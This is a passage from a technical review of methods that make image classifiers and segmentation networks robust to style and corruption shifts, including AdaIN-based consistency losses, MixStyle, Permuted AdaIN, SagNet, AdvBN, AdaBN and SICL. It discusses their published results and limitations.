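Matching feature maps position by position suits noise, blur and colour changes because they leave every object in place, which style transfer does not guarantee. AdaIN applies the painting's texture to the whole picture, including the background, so a smooth sky may gain brushstrokes with visible edges. The decoder works from a coarse feature map, so thin contours can also shift by a few pixels or vanish. Where the two images no longer show the same pattern at the same position, a strict loss pushes the network to respond to neither pattern.

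The harm from a small shift depends on the layer. Neighbouring positions in ResNet-50's feature maps are 4 input pixels apart in the first stage and 32 in the last. A contour that moves by 4 pixels therefore moves one full position in the first stage but only an eighth of a position in the last.

### Matching by position, by average and by contrast

Suppose one channel responds to vertical contours, and its activations at four neighbouring positions of a photograph are 0, 4, 0 and 0. The table compares two losses for four possible stylised copies.

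| What stylisation does | Activations in the copy | Mean squared difference by position | Squared difference of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the contour | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the contour | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Erases the contour | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Adds strokes everywhere | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 9 |

The position-wise loss is twice as high for a displaced contour as for a missing one. A network can reduce this loss by weakening the channel or by spreading its response over neighbouring positions. Both make the contour less precise, although the method is meant to strengthen the use of shape.

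Pooled matching averages each channel over all positions before comparing them, so it tolerates the displaced contour. It also tolerates every other rearrangement, so it cannot distinguish two different outlines with the same amount of vertical contour. In early layers, the channel mean is also one of the two statistics that AdaIN overwrites, so the loss compares the photograph's mean with one that is probably closer to the painting's. Pooling makes more sense in late layers, where channels tend to respond to parts of objects.

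*Semantic-Aware Domain Generalized Segmentation* (Peng, Lei and colleagues, 2022) averages the features within each class and aligns these averages between images in different styles. The features of a road can then vary from place to place, as long as their average stays the same. But this requires a class label for every pixel, which ordinary classification datasets lack.

Contrastive matching requires only that a feature be more similar to its counterpart than to features of other classes. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2022), in *WildNet*, use such a loss to train networks on street scenes. Write z_i for the feature vector at position i of the original, z′_i for the vector at the same position of the stylised version, and y_i for the class of that pixel. All vectors have length one, so their dot product measures similarity. The loss at position i is

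$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\exp(z_i \cdot z'_i/\tau) + \sum_{j:\, y_j \neq y_i} \exp(z_i \cdot z'_j/\tau)}$$

with τ = 0.07. Take a single position of another class for comparison. If the similarity is 0.6 to the true counterpart and 0.2 to the other position, the loss is only 0.003, even though the counterparts differ considerably. If the similarities are 0.95 and 0.90, the loss is 0.40, because the two classes are now hard to separate. The loss therefore tolerates some disagreement and also discourages constant features. It still assumes that position i shows the same thing in both versions. If a contour has moved so far that position i now shows background, the loss pulls object and background together.

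### Keeping the contours in place

One remedy is to use a style transfer method that distorts images less. In *Image Stylization for Robust Features*, Melekhov, Brostow and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise the same physical point in different photographs, a task that depends on exact positions. They chose a photorealistic stylisation method because it preserves edges and objects, unlike methods designed for artistic styles. They made 60 stylised copies of each training image, ten for each of six conditions such as night, rain and snow.

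They then used the matched points to work out where 191 night-time photographs of Aachen had been taken. With colour augmentation alone, the system located 66.5 per cent of them to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees. Adding stylised pairs raised this to 72.3 per cent, or 11 more photographs, while the result for daytime photographs barely changed (87.4 and 87.9 per cent). Training features to agree at each position can therefore be useful when the edges survive, but weather and darkness change an image much less than a painting's brushwork does.

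The other remedy is to stylise feature maps inside the network instead of pixels. AdaIN only scales and shifts the values in each channel, so the peaks of a feature map stay in place. Lee and colleagues show an example in which a network segments a street scene correctly from its ordinary features but fails once those features carry another image's statistics. Changed statistics can therefore cause failure even when contours are not displaced. Matching features position by position is well founded here, but it is also easier in one respect, because AdaIN does not add brushstrokes at new places as stylising the picture does.

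### Stylised pairing training

Guan, Zhao and Liu (2022), in *Stylized Pairing for Robust Adversarial Defense*, match photographs with their stylised copies at the end of the network, which avoids the problem of positions. They aimed to defend classifiers against adversarial perturbations without generating any during training. They suspected that such perturbations succeed partly because networks depend on texture.

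They pair each training image x with a copy x′ made by the pretrained AdaIN network of Huang and Belongie. The loss for a batch of m pairs is

$$L = J + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert F(x_i) - F(x'_i) \rVert^2$$

where J is the classification loss on both the images and their copies, and F gives the class scores before the softmax. Pairing therefore does not match intermediate feature maps, as the FMA loss does. It is a little stricter than matching probabilities, because the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 4, but their mean squared difference is 9.

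Guan and colleagues trained ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss. They took 100 steps of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no value could change by more than 0.01. That is about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 255, where the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8.

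Networks trained with pairing resisted this attack better than ordinarily trained ones in every combination. On ImageNet they did about as well as adversarially trained ones. But the adversarial baseline was weak. It used an older method with perturbations of 0.1, ten times the largest change possible in the test, so the comparison provides little evidence about adversarial training with stronger attacks such as PGD.

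For the ablation, the researchers removed the pairing term and kept the stylised images. A ResNet-34 trained this way on the ImageNet classes was less accurate under attack than one trained with the term, and they report similar results for the other datasets and architectures. This comparison isolates the term's effect, but the curves are based on 100 images, so a gap of a few points could be chance. The experiments also tested only adversarial perturbations, not stylised or corrupted images, so they do not show whether pairing improves robustness to a new style.

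Another result suggests that the two kinds of robustness may differ. Training with one fixed style gave better resistance to the attack than training with randomly chosen styles, whereas in the street-scene experiments of Eisenhardt and colleagues, a large variety of paintings worked better than a few. A network trained on a single style could learn to cancel that style, which would help little with others.

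Accuracy on clean images fell in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset. On the ImageNet classes it fell by 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points, for example from 79.0 to 77.5 per cent for ResNet-34. The baseline networks were trained without stylised images, so either the stylised images or the pairing term could have caused the drop.

### Structure-aware feature stylisation

A loss can require that the same contours be recoverable from the features of a photograph and its stylised copy, without requiring the features to be equal. In *Structure-aware feature stylization for domain generalization*, Cheraghalikhani, Noori and colleagues (2024) train a classifier together with a decoder that outputs the edges of the input image. During training they often alter the features after the network's first two blocks with MixStyle, which mixes an image's channel statistics with those of another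 image. The decoder must still reproduce the edges that the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm with no learned parameters, finds in the original photograph. They discard the decoder after training.

The loss lets the features change with the style, as long as the decoder can still recover the contours from them. Constant features cannot satisfy it, because different photographs have different edges. The edge map is also a valid target, because MixStyle does not move the contours. If a stylised picture's contours had moved, the decoder would have to draw some lines where the picture no longer has them.

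The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on three domains of PACS and tested it on the fourth. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 74.8 | 95.9 | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| Feature stylisation only | 84.4 | 78.7 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 83.8 |
| Edge drawing only | 79.2 | 78.9 | 93.4 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
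| Both | 85.5 | 79.9 | 96.8 | 82.3 | 86.1 |

Edge drawing alone raised accuracy most on sketches, by almost 11 points, and lowered it on art and photographs. An edge map looks much like a sketch, so the decoder's task may have prepared the network for that test domain in particular. The sketch score of 82.3 per cent is also the best from 20 settings that Cheraghalikhani and colleagues compared on the sketches themselves. But even the worst setting reached 79.7 per cent, which is above either component alone.

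Used separately, the two components gained a total of 6.5 points, and used together they gained 6.2, as one would expect if feature stylisation and edge drawing helped independently. To show that consistency across styles matters, the researchers would need to test a network that classifies stylised features but draws edges only from unaltered ones.

The full method also scored higher than ordinary training on other collections. With a ResNet-50, it reached 80.7 per cent on VLCS (photographs from four sources), 70.2 on OfficeHome (household and office objects in four renditions) and 46.1 on DomainNet (345 classes in six domains). An earlier publication reported 77.3, 66.5 and 40.9 for ordinary training. On Digits-DG, which consists of four collections of digits in different fonts and colours, the method scored 81.4 per cent, compared with 73.7 for ordinary training and 76.5 for MixStyle.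 None of these tests measured the effect of the edge task separately from the other parts of the training.

### Evidence from semantic segmentation

In semantic segmentation, the training data label every pixel, and researchers have tried more elaborate ways of matching features. Most train on video-game scenes and test on real streets, as Eisenhardt and colleagues did. The scores below are again average percentages of overlap.

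Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *SiamDoGe*, pass two recoloured views of one scene through the same network and shift the feature statistics of each view towards those of the other in the first two layers. They then match both the late features and the predictions, with a weight for each position. With f¹ and g¹ for the first-layer features of the two views, f⁶ and g⁶ for those of the sixth layer, and C for the number of channels in the layer concerned, the weight S and the feature loss at position (h, w) are

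$$S_{hw} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \big|f^1_{chw} - g^1_{chw}\big|, \qquad \ell_{hw} = \frac{S_{hw}}{C} \sum_c \big|f^6_{chw} - g^6_{chw}\big|$$

The consistency loss weights each position in proportion to how much its early features differ between the photograph and the stylised copy, so a position with a difference of 0.5 counts five times as much as one with a difference of 0.1. The reasoning is that positions with similar early features are already robust and need little further training. No gradient flows through these weights, so the network cannot reduce the loss simply by shrinking them.

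This works because recolouring leaves contours in place. Artistic stylisation can replace contours with brushstrokes, and early features would differ most in those places, where there is least reason to make them agree. Stylised images might therefore need the opposite weighting.

Wu and colleagues also trained with each term alone. They judge the feature term more important, so it presumably gave the better of the two results.

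| Consistency terms | Trained on real streets | Trained on the video game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.63 | 33.37 |
| Predictions only | 44.85 | 32.80 |
| Features only | 46.79 | 34.12 |
| Both, equal weight everywhere | 45.76 | 35.53 |
| Both, weighted by feature distance | 46.92 | 35.75 |

On this reading, matching features gained 2.2 points with real training images and 0.8 with synthetic ones. Matching predictions gained 0.2 points with real images and lost 0.6 with synthetic ones. Repeated runs in Eisenhardt and colleagues' similar experiments varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so only the larger differences deserve much confidence. The benefit of the weighting, 1.2 points in one setting and 0.2 in the other, is uncertain for the same reason.

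WildNet gives features the statistics of ImageNet photographs and combines several losses. Lee and colleagues added them one after another to a ResNet-50 trained on the video game:

- ordinary training scored 39.1;
- contrastive matching of features raised this to 43.5;
- a classification loss on the stylised features raised it to 45.5;
- a KL divergence between the two predictions raised it to 46.3.

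The feature term appears far more valuable than the output (KL) term, partly because it was added earlier. It was the first loss to use stylised features, so its 4.4 points include whatever the new styles contribute by themselves. The feature term also includes a second contrastive loss, which pulls each feature towards the most similar one from the ImageNet photographs. Without that second loss, the complete method scored 45.0. The KL term was added last, when less remained to be gained. It raised the score on three of the five test collections and slightly lowered it on the other two.

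*Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2022) introduced SHADE, a method that creates new styles by recombining feature statistics from the training images. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) describes its two consistency terms: a Jensen-Shannon divergence between predictions in different styles, and a term that keeps the network's features close to those of a frozen network trained on ImageNet.

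An extended study, *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* (SHADE, 2022), compared the output term with an ordinary classification loss on the same generated styles. Adding the output term improved segmentation by 4.0 points and average accuracy in image classification by 4.6 points. In classification, the feature term added 1.2 points on its own and 1.6 when combined with the output term. But the feature term preserves what the network learned from ImageNet rather than comparing an image with its stylised version. SHADE therefore provides good evidence for output consistency but little about the kind of feature matching used in SiamDoGe and WildNet.

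### From segmentation to classification

The advantage of matching features in SiamDoGe may not carry over to classifiers. A segmentation network must classify each position, so position-wise agreement directly serves its task. A ResNet classifier averages its last feature map over all positions before it predicts a class, so it can do without exact locations. Contrastive matching also needs pixel labels to determine which positions belong to different classes. With only one label per image, it would have to compare whole images. The tests also differ, since real streets resemble video game scenes far more closely than paintings resemble photographs.

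None of the classification experiments with stylised pairing, structure-aware stylisation or SHADE separately measures the effect of a loss between the intermediate features of a photograph and those of its stylised copy. Kapoor and colleagues tested a feature loss separately, but for noise, blur and colour changes, and it performed about as well as stability training. To settle this for stylised images, an experiment would need to keep the images and the classification loss fixed, add output consistency, and then add feature matching at one layer at a time. It would also need to test on styles not used in training.

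Even in segmentation, these losses now account for a small part of the progress. Schwonberg and Gottschalk list average scores on three collections of real street images for networks trained on the video game. With a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, WildNet scored 44.9, SHADE 45.3 and the best method 48.0. SoRA, which adapts a large vision transformer pretrained on a much broader collection of images, scored 68.3.

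## Perturbing and realigning feature statistics

Researchers can change a classifier's channel means and standard deviations, the same statistics AdaIN changes, during training without using paintings or a decoder. They can also keep training unchanged and correct the trained network's statistics when the test images look different from the training images.

### Swapping statistics between images

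Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, exchange statistics between the images of a training batch. Write x_i for one layer's feature map of image i, and π for a random reordering of the batch. The layer then outputs

$$\mathrm{pAdaIN}(x_i) = \sigma(x_{\pi(i)})\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + \mu(x_{\pi(i)})$$

In a swap, each image keeps its label and spatial pattern but takes the mean and standard deviation of another image's channels. The swap occurs with probability 0.01 after each convolution, just before batch normalisation. A ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions, so about 41 per cent of training batches have at least one swap. There are no swaps at test time.

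Batch normalisation does not cancel the swap, because it subtracts the same mean from every image. In a batch of two images with channel means of 2 and 6, the batch mean is 4 before and after the swap, but the image that was below the batch mean is now above it.

Permuted AdaIN raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.1 to 77.7 per cent and on ImageNet-Sketch from 24.5 to 26.0. Mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 72.8, but part of this drop may be due to longer training. Nuriel and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, while the baseline's scores on every corruption seem to come from the standard network of Hendrycks and Dietterich.

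Nuriel and colleagues distinguish reliance on texture from reliance on global statistics such as brightness and overall colour. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on their frozen networks to recognise 64 kinds of surface. The classifier was most accurate at the swap probability that also gave the best accuracy on ImageNet, and shape bias did not fall. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on photographs and stylised images recognised surfaces with 88.7 per cent accuracy, against 89.2 per cent for a standard network. That difference is little evidence of a loss, but the experiment indicates that a network can become more robust without discarding information about texture.

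The replacement statistics have to be realistic. When the researchers drew them from a normal distribution instead of from another image, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.8 to 57.3 per cent.

### Mixing statistics

MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, blends the statistics of two images instead of exchanging them. With x̃ for the feature map of the partner image and λ for a random weight between 0 and 1,

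$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x) = \big(\lambda\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\sigma(\tilde{x})\big)\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \lambda\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\mu(\tilde{x})$$

This is the same as blending the original features with their AdaIN version at a stylisation strength of 1 − λ. Zhou and colleagues draw λ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about 81 per cent of the draws within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Most images therefore keep nearly all of their own statistics or take on nearly all of their partner's. They apply MixStyle to half of the training batches and turn it off at test time.

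On PACS, a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the unseen domain depended strongly on where the researchers inserted MixStyle.

| Residual blocks followed by MixStyle | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| 1 | 80.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 75.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3 |

The drop after the fourth block occurs because the network averages each channel of its last feature map over all positions, so the final classifier receives only the channel means. If an image of a dog is given the channel means of an image of a guitar at this point, the classifier receives exactly the guitar's features with the label "dog".

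Permuted AdaIN gave a different result on CIFAR-100, where swaps in the third and fourth blocks raised accuracy from 76.1 to 78.1 per cent and swaps in the first block alone did not help. Its swaps are much rarer and happen inside a residual block, whose shortcut connection carries the original features past them. The test images also had the same style as the training images, so the experiment measured ordinary accuracy rather than tolerance of new styles.

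Mixing an image's feature statistics with those of an image from another domain works better than mixing within the same domain. Zhou and colleagues got 80.4 per cent accuracy on PACS when they mixed only within a domain, 82.8 per cent with randomly chosen partner images, and 83.7 per cent when each partner came from a different domain. Mixing the statistics rather than replacing them matters less, since complete replacement still gave 82.1 per cent. Permuted AdaIN does about as well, with 82.5 per cent on PACS in its own study.

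MixStyle also helped networks recognise the same person in pictures from a different set of cameras. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to also mix in the statistics of unlabelled images, for which the network supplies provisional labels.

### Separating style from content

A network trained with MixStyle may still use feature statistics to predict the class if they remain informative. The style-agnostic network (SagNet) adds a penalty against this. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, split a classifier into a feature extractor (its early stages) and a content branch (the rest), then add a style branch with the same structure as the content branch.

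The content branch receives features whose style is randomised by blending the statistics of two images, as in MixStyle, but with a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The branch learns to predict the label of the image that supplies the spatial pattern.

The style branch receives the opposite combination. With z for the features of the labelled image and z′ for those of a random one,

$$\mathrm{CR}(z, z') = \sigma(z)\,\frac{z' - \mu(z')}{\sigma(z')} + \mu(z)$$

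If z comes from a cat and z′ from a car, the result has the layout of the car and the statistics of the cat, and the style branch learns to answer "cat". It can succeed only if the statistics reveal the class. The feature extractor therefore trains against it, with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

where p_k is the probability that the style branch gives to class k out of K. The loss is lowest when all classes are equally probable, which means that the style branch can only guess. This loss changes only the scales and shifts of the extractor's normalisation layers. After training, the researchers discard the style branch and the randomisation, so the finished network is as fast as an ordinary one.

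In a ResNet-18 trained on 16 broad ImageNet classes, raising λ_adv increased shape bias and made it harder for a separate classifier to tell the features of photographs from those of cue-conflict images. Nam and colleagues conclude that shape-biased features carry over better between domains. But λ_adv affects both measurements, so their correlation does not show that one causes the other. Features from the two kinds of image can also become harder to tell apart because they have lost information about the class, and Nam and colleagues note that a larger λ_adv does not always improve accuracy.

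SagNet can also use output consistency. For unlabelled images, Nam and colleagues add the squared difference between the predictions with and without randomised style to the training loss. In effect, this compares a photograph with a restyled version of itself without generating a stylised image.

### Searching for the most damaging statistics

The statistics of a random partner may be easy for the network to handle. Adversarial batch normalisation (AdvBN) instead uses optimisation to search for the statistics that harm the classifier most. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

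They start from a trained network and cut it in two after one layer. Write f for the feature map that the lower part computes for a batch, μ(f) for the mean of each channel over the whole batch, and h_θ for the upper part with weights θ. Two multipliers per channel alter the statistics:

$$f_{\mathrm{adv}} = \delta_\sigma\,(f - \mu(f)) + \delta_\mu\,\mu(f)$$

With both multipliers at 1, the features do not change. Suppose a channel has a batch mean of 4 and the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four positions. With δ_σ = 0.2 and δ_μ = 1.8, the values become 6.6, 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8. They are now all high and differ little between positions.

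Training solves two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta - 1| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(f_{\mathrm{adv}}), y\big) + \ell\big(h_\theta(f), y\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the classification loss, y the correct labels and ε the largest change allowed. For each batch, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It computes f once with the lower layers, which stay fixed throughout.
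2. It sets all multipliers to 1.
3. It measures how the loss would respond to each multiplier, moves every multiplier by 0.2 in the direction that increases the loss, and clips it to the allowed range. It repeats this six times.
4. It updates the upper layers to reduce the sum of the losses on the clean and the altered features.

Step 3 is the inner search, and step 4 is the outer update. The search is a projected gradient descent attack, like those on pixels, but it changes only two numbers per channel for the whole batch. The default ε is 1.1, so a multiplier can lie between −0.1 and 2.1. The search can therefore erase a channel's spatial pattern or faintly invert it, which goes beyond any ordinary change of style.

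Shu and colleagues place AdvBN after the first of a ResNet-50's four groups of residual blocks and train for 20 epochs. The upper part of the network has two sets of batch normalisation layers, a main set for clean features and an auxiliary set for altered ones.

### Results of AdvBN

Shu and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-Instagram, which contains 20 versions of the ImageNet validation photographs, each with a different Instagram filter. All columns except mean corruption error give top-1 accuracy in per cent.

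| Training of ResNet-50 | Stylized | Sketch | Instagram | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.4 | 24.1 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| Adversarial changes to pixels | 9.1 | 25.3 | 68.2 | 73.7 |
| Stylised images and photographs | 10.4 | 26.9 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| AdvBN | 11.9 | 27.9 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| AutoAugment | 8.2 | 26.7 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| AutoAugment + AdvBN | 14.1 | 30.3 | 71.1 | 68.6 |
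| AugMix | 11.2 | 28.5 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| AugMix + AdvBN | 13.6 | 28.7 | 71.1 | 64.6 |

AdvBN alone improved every score and raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1 to 77.0 per cent. The best evidence for the method itself comes from two networks trained with AutoAugment, a learned set of image alterations, because both had 20 epochs of additional training. The network that also used AdvBN had 3.5 points lower corruption error and 5.9 points higher accuracy on stylised images.

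The comparison with stylised training is not entirely fair, because the corruption error of 73.8 matches that of the network that Geirhos and colleagues fine-tuned on photographs after joint training. Before that fine-tuning, the network's corruption error was 69.3, better than AdvBN's. If the comparison used the fine-tuned network, its score of 10.4 per cent on Stylized-ImageNet suggests that training on photographs again removes nearly all the tolerance a network has gained for new styles.

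Some of AdvBN's advantage also depends on knowing the test set. The researchers used the main normalisation layers for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Instagram and the auxiliary ones for sketches and stylised images. They chose the layers for each set by how far a standard network's accuracy fell on it, which requires labelled test images. AdvBN scored 11.9 per cent on stylised images and 27.9 per cent on sketches with the auxiliary layers, but 9.0 and 26.4 per cent with the main ones.

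Performance worsened on some corruptions, which the averages do not show. Adding AdvBN to AugMix reduced the error on the strongest Gaussian noise from 94 to 84 per cent but increased it on the strongest motion blur from 71 to 80 per cent.

To find the best position, Shu and colleagues moved AdvBN to deeper layers, with AutoAugment in every case.

| Position of AdvBN | Photographs | Mean corruption error | Instagram | Sketch | Stylized |
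|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After group 1 | 76.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 30.3 | 14.1 |
| After group 2 | 76.2 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 33.2 | 19.5 |
| After group 3 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.5 | 26.1 | 11.0 |

The default position is best for filters and corruptions. For sketches and stylised images, which differ more from photographs, the middle position is clearly better. The deepest position is worst on every set. Shu and colleagues suggest that damaged high-level features are too chaotic to learn from, or that too few layers remain to train. Strengthening the search with more steps and a wider range steadily lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, while accuracy on the shifted sets rose and then fell.

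The researchers also compared the distribution of each channel's activations on photographs and on shifted images. In the deeper layers, the two distributions were much closer in a network trained with AdvBN than in a standard one. However, the comparison uses only each channel's mean and standard deviation over a whole dataset, so it does not show that a photograph and its stylised copy have similar features. The AdvBN network still misclassifies 88 per cent of stylised images.

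AdvBN helped with segmentation too. Shu and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated street scenes in one kind of weather or light and tested them in other conditions. AdvBN had a higher overlap score than the baseline in all 20 combinations, although it also had 30 more epochs of training. For example, a network trained on a city in spring scored 55.4 with AdvBN and 49.7 without it on the same city at night.

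### What the decoder alone does

To visualise the altered statistics, Shu and colleagues applied AdvBN to the features of a VGG-19 encoder and turned the result into images with a decoder of the same design as Huang and Belongie's. A standard ResNet-50 classified 1.6 per cent of these images correctly. On control images decoded from the unaltered features, its accuracy was 45.8 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent on the original photographs.

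The decoder alone lowers accuracy by 30 points, before any change of style. Stylized-ImageNet was made with a separately trained decoder, so the loss there may differ, but the decoder probably causes part of the usual drop in accuracy on that dataset too. AdvBN training helped little, with accuracy of 46.8 per cent on the reconstructions and 4.7 per cent on the altered pictures.

### Re-estimating statistics at test time

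Adaptive batch normalisation, or AdaBN, needs no special training. If the test images are foggy, the means and standard deviations that batch normalisation stored during training no longer fit. AdaBN computes new ones from a collection of unlabelled test images and changes nothing else. With s for the training data and t for the test data, the effect on a channel is

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\,(x - \mu_t) + \mu_s$$

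*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) examines when realigning feature statistics works. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet sets and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. For the last column, the researchers cropped and flipped the test images as in training when computing the new statistics, but not when classifying.

| Test images | Original network | AdaBN | AdaBN with training augmentation |
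|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |

AdaBN helps most with corruptions but lowers accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs whose style hardly differs from ImageNet's. Burns and Steinhardt explain the gains with the example of a channel that detects green, which is evidence for frogs. If all test images turn greener, only a very green image should count as evidence for a frog, and subtracting the new mean achieves this.

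The correction is exact if the shift multiplies a channel by one number and adds another, and both numbers are the same at every position and in every image. Burns and Steinhardt describe three ways this condition fails.

Realigning feature statistics can cause errors when the mix of classes changes. Suppose a feature averages −2 for one class and 2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the network decides by its sign. If seven eighths of the test images belong to the first class, the overall mean is −1.5. Shifting this mean back to zero moves the first class from −2 to −0.5 and raises its error rate from 2 to 31 per cent, although no image has changed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, AdaBN's accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Leaving the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unchanged kept accuracy high, because deep layers carry more information about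 the class.

AdaBN can lower accuracy when only some positions in an image change. In one experiment, a black border covered the edges of each image, leaving a quarter of the area visible. AdaBN rescaled the intact centre to compensate for the border, which lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 52.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6 to 11.8 per cent on TinyImageNet.

Random crops during training give only some CIFAR-10 images a dark margin, and test images have none. AdaBN compensates for the missing margins by shifting all activations. This explains why it loses two points on clean test images and why matching the augmentation removes the loss.

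The last condition matters for style. Burns and Steinhardt adapted the network separately to each type and severity of corruption, so all images in a collection were damaged in the same way. In Stylized-ImageNet, each image has the style of a different painting, and a single correction can remove only what these styles have in common. The relative gain of 43 per cent is three percentage points in absolute terms. A collection in one style might benefit more, but a network in use would need its images grouped by style.

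AdaBN also brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a network is 80 per cent confident about each of 100 images and right about 60 of them, the gap is 20 points. On Stylized-ImageNet, AdaBN reduced this error from 30.9 to 12.9 points.

### Agreement across styles as a measure of confidence

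Other methods go further than AdaBN and keep training the network on the unlabelled test images. Many reward confident predictions, so confidence tends to rise whether or not the predictions are correct. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes SICL, "style invariance as a correctness likelihood", which judges a prediction by whether it stays the same when the style changes.

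SICL perturbs the first-layer statistics of each test image with random noise:

$$\mu' = \mu + d\,\epsilon_\mu, \qquad \sigma' = \sigma + d\,\epsilon_\sigma$$

The two ε are draws from a standard normal distribution, and d is the standard deviation of the channel means within the current batch. The network classifies 20 such variants, and the initial confidence is the share of variants for which its answer matches the original one. If 18 of the 20 match, the initial confidence is 0.9.

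A network that has collapsed into always giving the same answer would score 1 on this measure. SICL therefore also adds noise to the spatial pattern while keeping the statistics fixed, and multiplies the initial confidence by the share of answers that change. If the initial confidence is 0.9 and 16 of 20 answers change, the final confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Oddly, an image so clear that all 20 answers stay the same would get a confidence of zero, however certain the answer is.

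The study combined SICL with five adaptation methods on two ResNets and two of them on a vision transformer. The table gives the average calibration error in points, for streams with one corruption at a time and streams in which the corruption keeps changing. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by a constant, which PseudoCal learns from mixtures of test images. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions made with randomly chosen units switched off.

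| Test stream | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one corruption | 21.9 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C, one corruption | 13.8 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption | 17.4 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing | 18.3 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing | 44.4 | 12.4 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet-C, changing | 15.4 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 |

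SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 settings. Nam and colleagues report an average improvement of 13 points over all the alternatives, including TransCal, whose average errors ranged from 18.6 to 48.1. SICL's lead over the best alternative in each row is smaller, between 2.5 and 8.3 points.

Perturbing the first, second or third block gave similar results, but perturbing the fourth gave much larger errors, in line with the MixStyle experiments. Five variants were enough to bring the calibration error below 10 points.

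SICL estimates whether a prediction is right but does not correct it. It can improve accuracy indirectly by keeping unsuitable images out of the adaptation. On a stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images mixed with handwritten digits, filtering with SICL raised accuracy from 75.4 to 76.4 per cent.

All these tests used common corruptions, not stylised images. If a network responds to a painting's texture as it would to an animal's fur, it may predict the same wrong class for all 20 variants, because changing the statistics does not move the painted strokes.

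### What two numbers per channel cannot represent

At the layer where they act, all of these methods can only multiply a channel by one number and add another. If a contour detector has the values 0, 4, 0 and 0 at neighbouring positions, a multiplier a and a shift b turn them into b, 4a + b, b and b. No choice of a and b can move the contour to the third position, or add a stroke at the fourth without also adding one at the first and third. For positive multipliers, the correlations between channels also stay the same.

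When Nuriel and colleagues swapped feature statistics between a cat and a patch of elephant skin inside an autoencoder, the cat took on the skin's overall colours but kept its fur. Optimisation-based style transfer also gave it the skin's wrinkles. Changing statistics can alter texture more in deeper layers, where a channel can represent a whole texture. In Shu and colleagues' pictures, altered statistics smoothed a dog's fur and removed a zebra's stripes. But strengthening a texture channel strengthens it only where it already responds, and a painter's strokes need not fall in those places.

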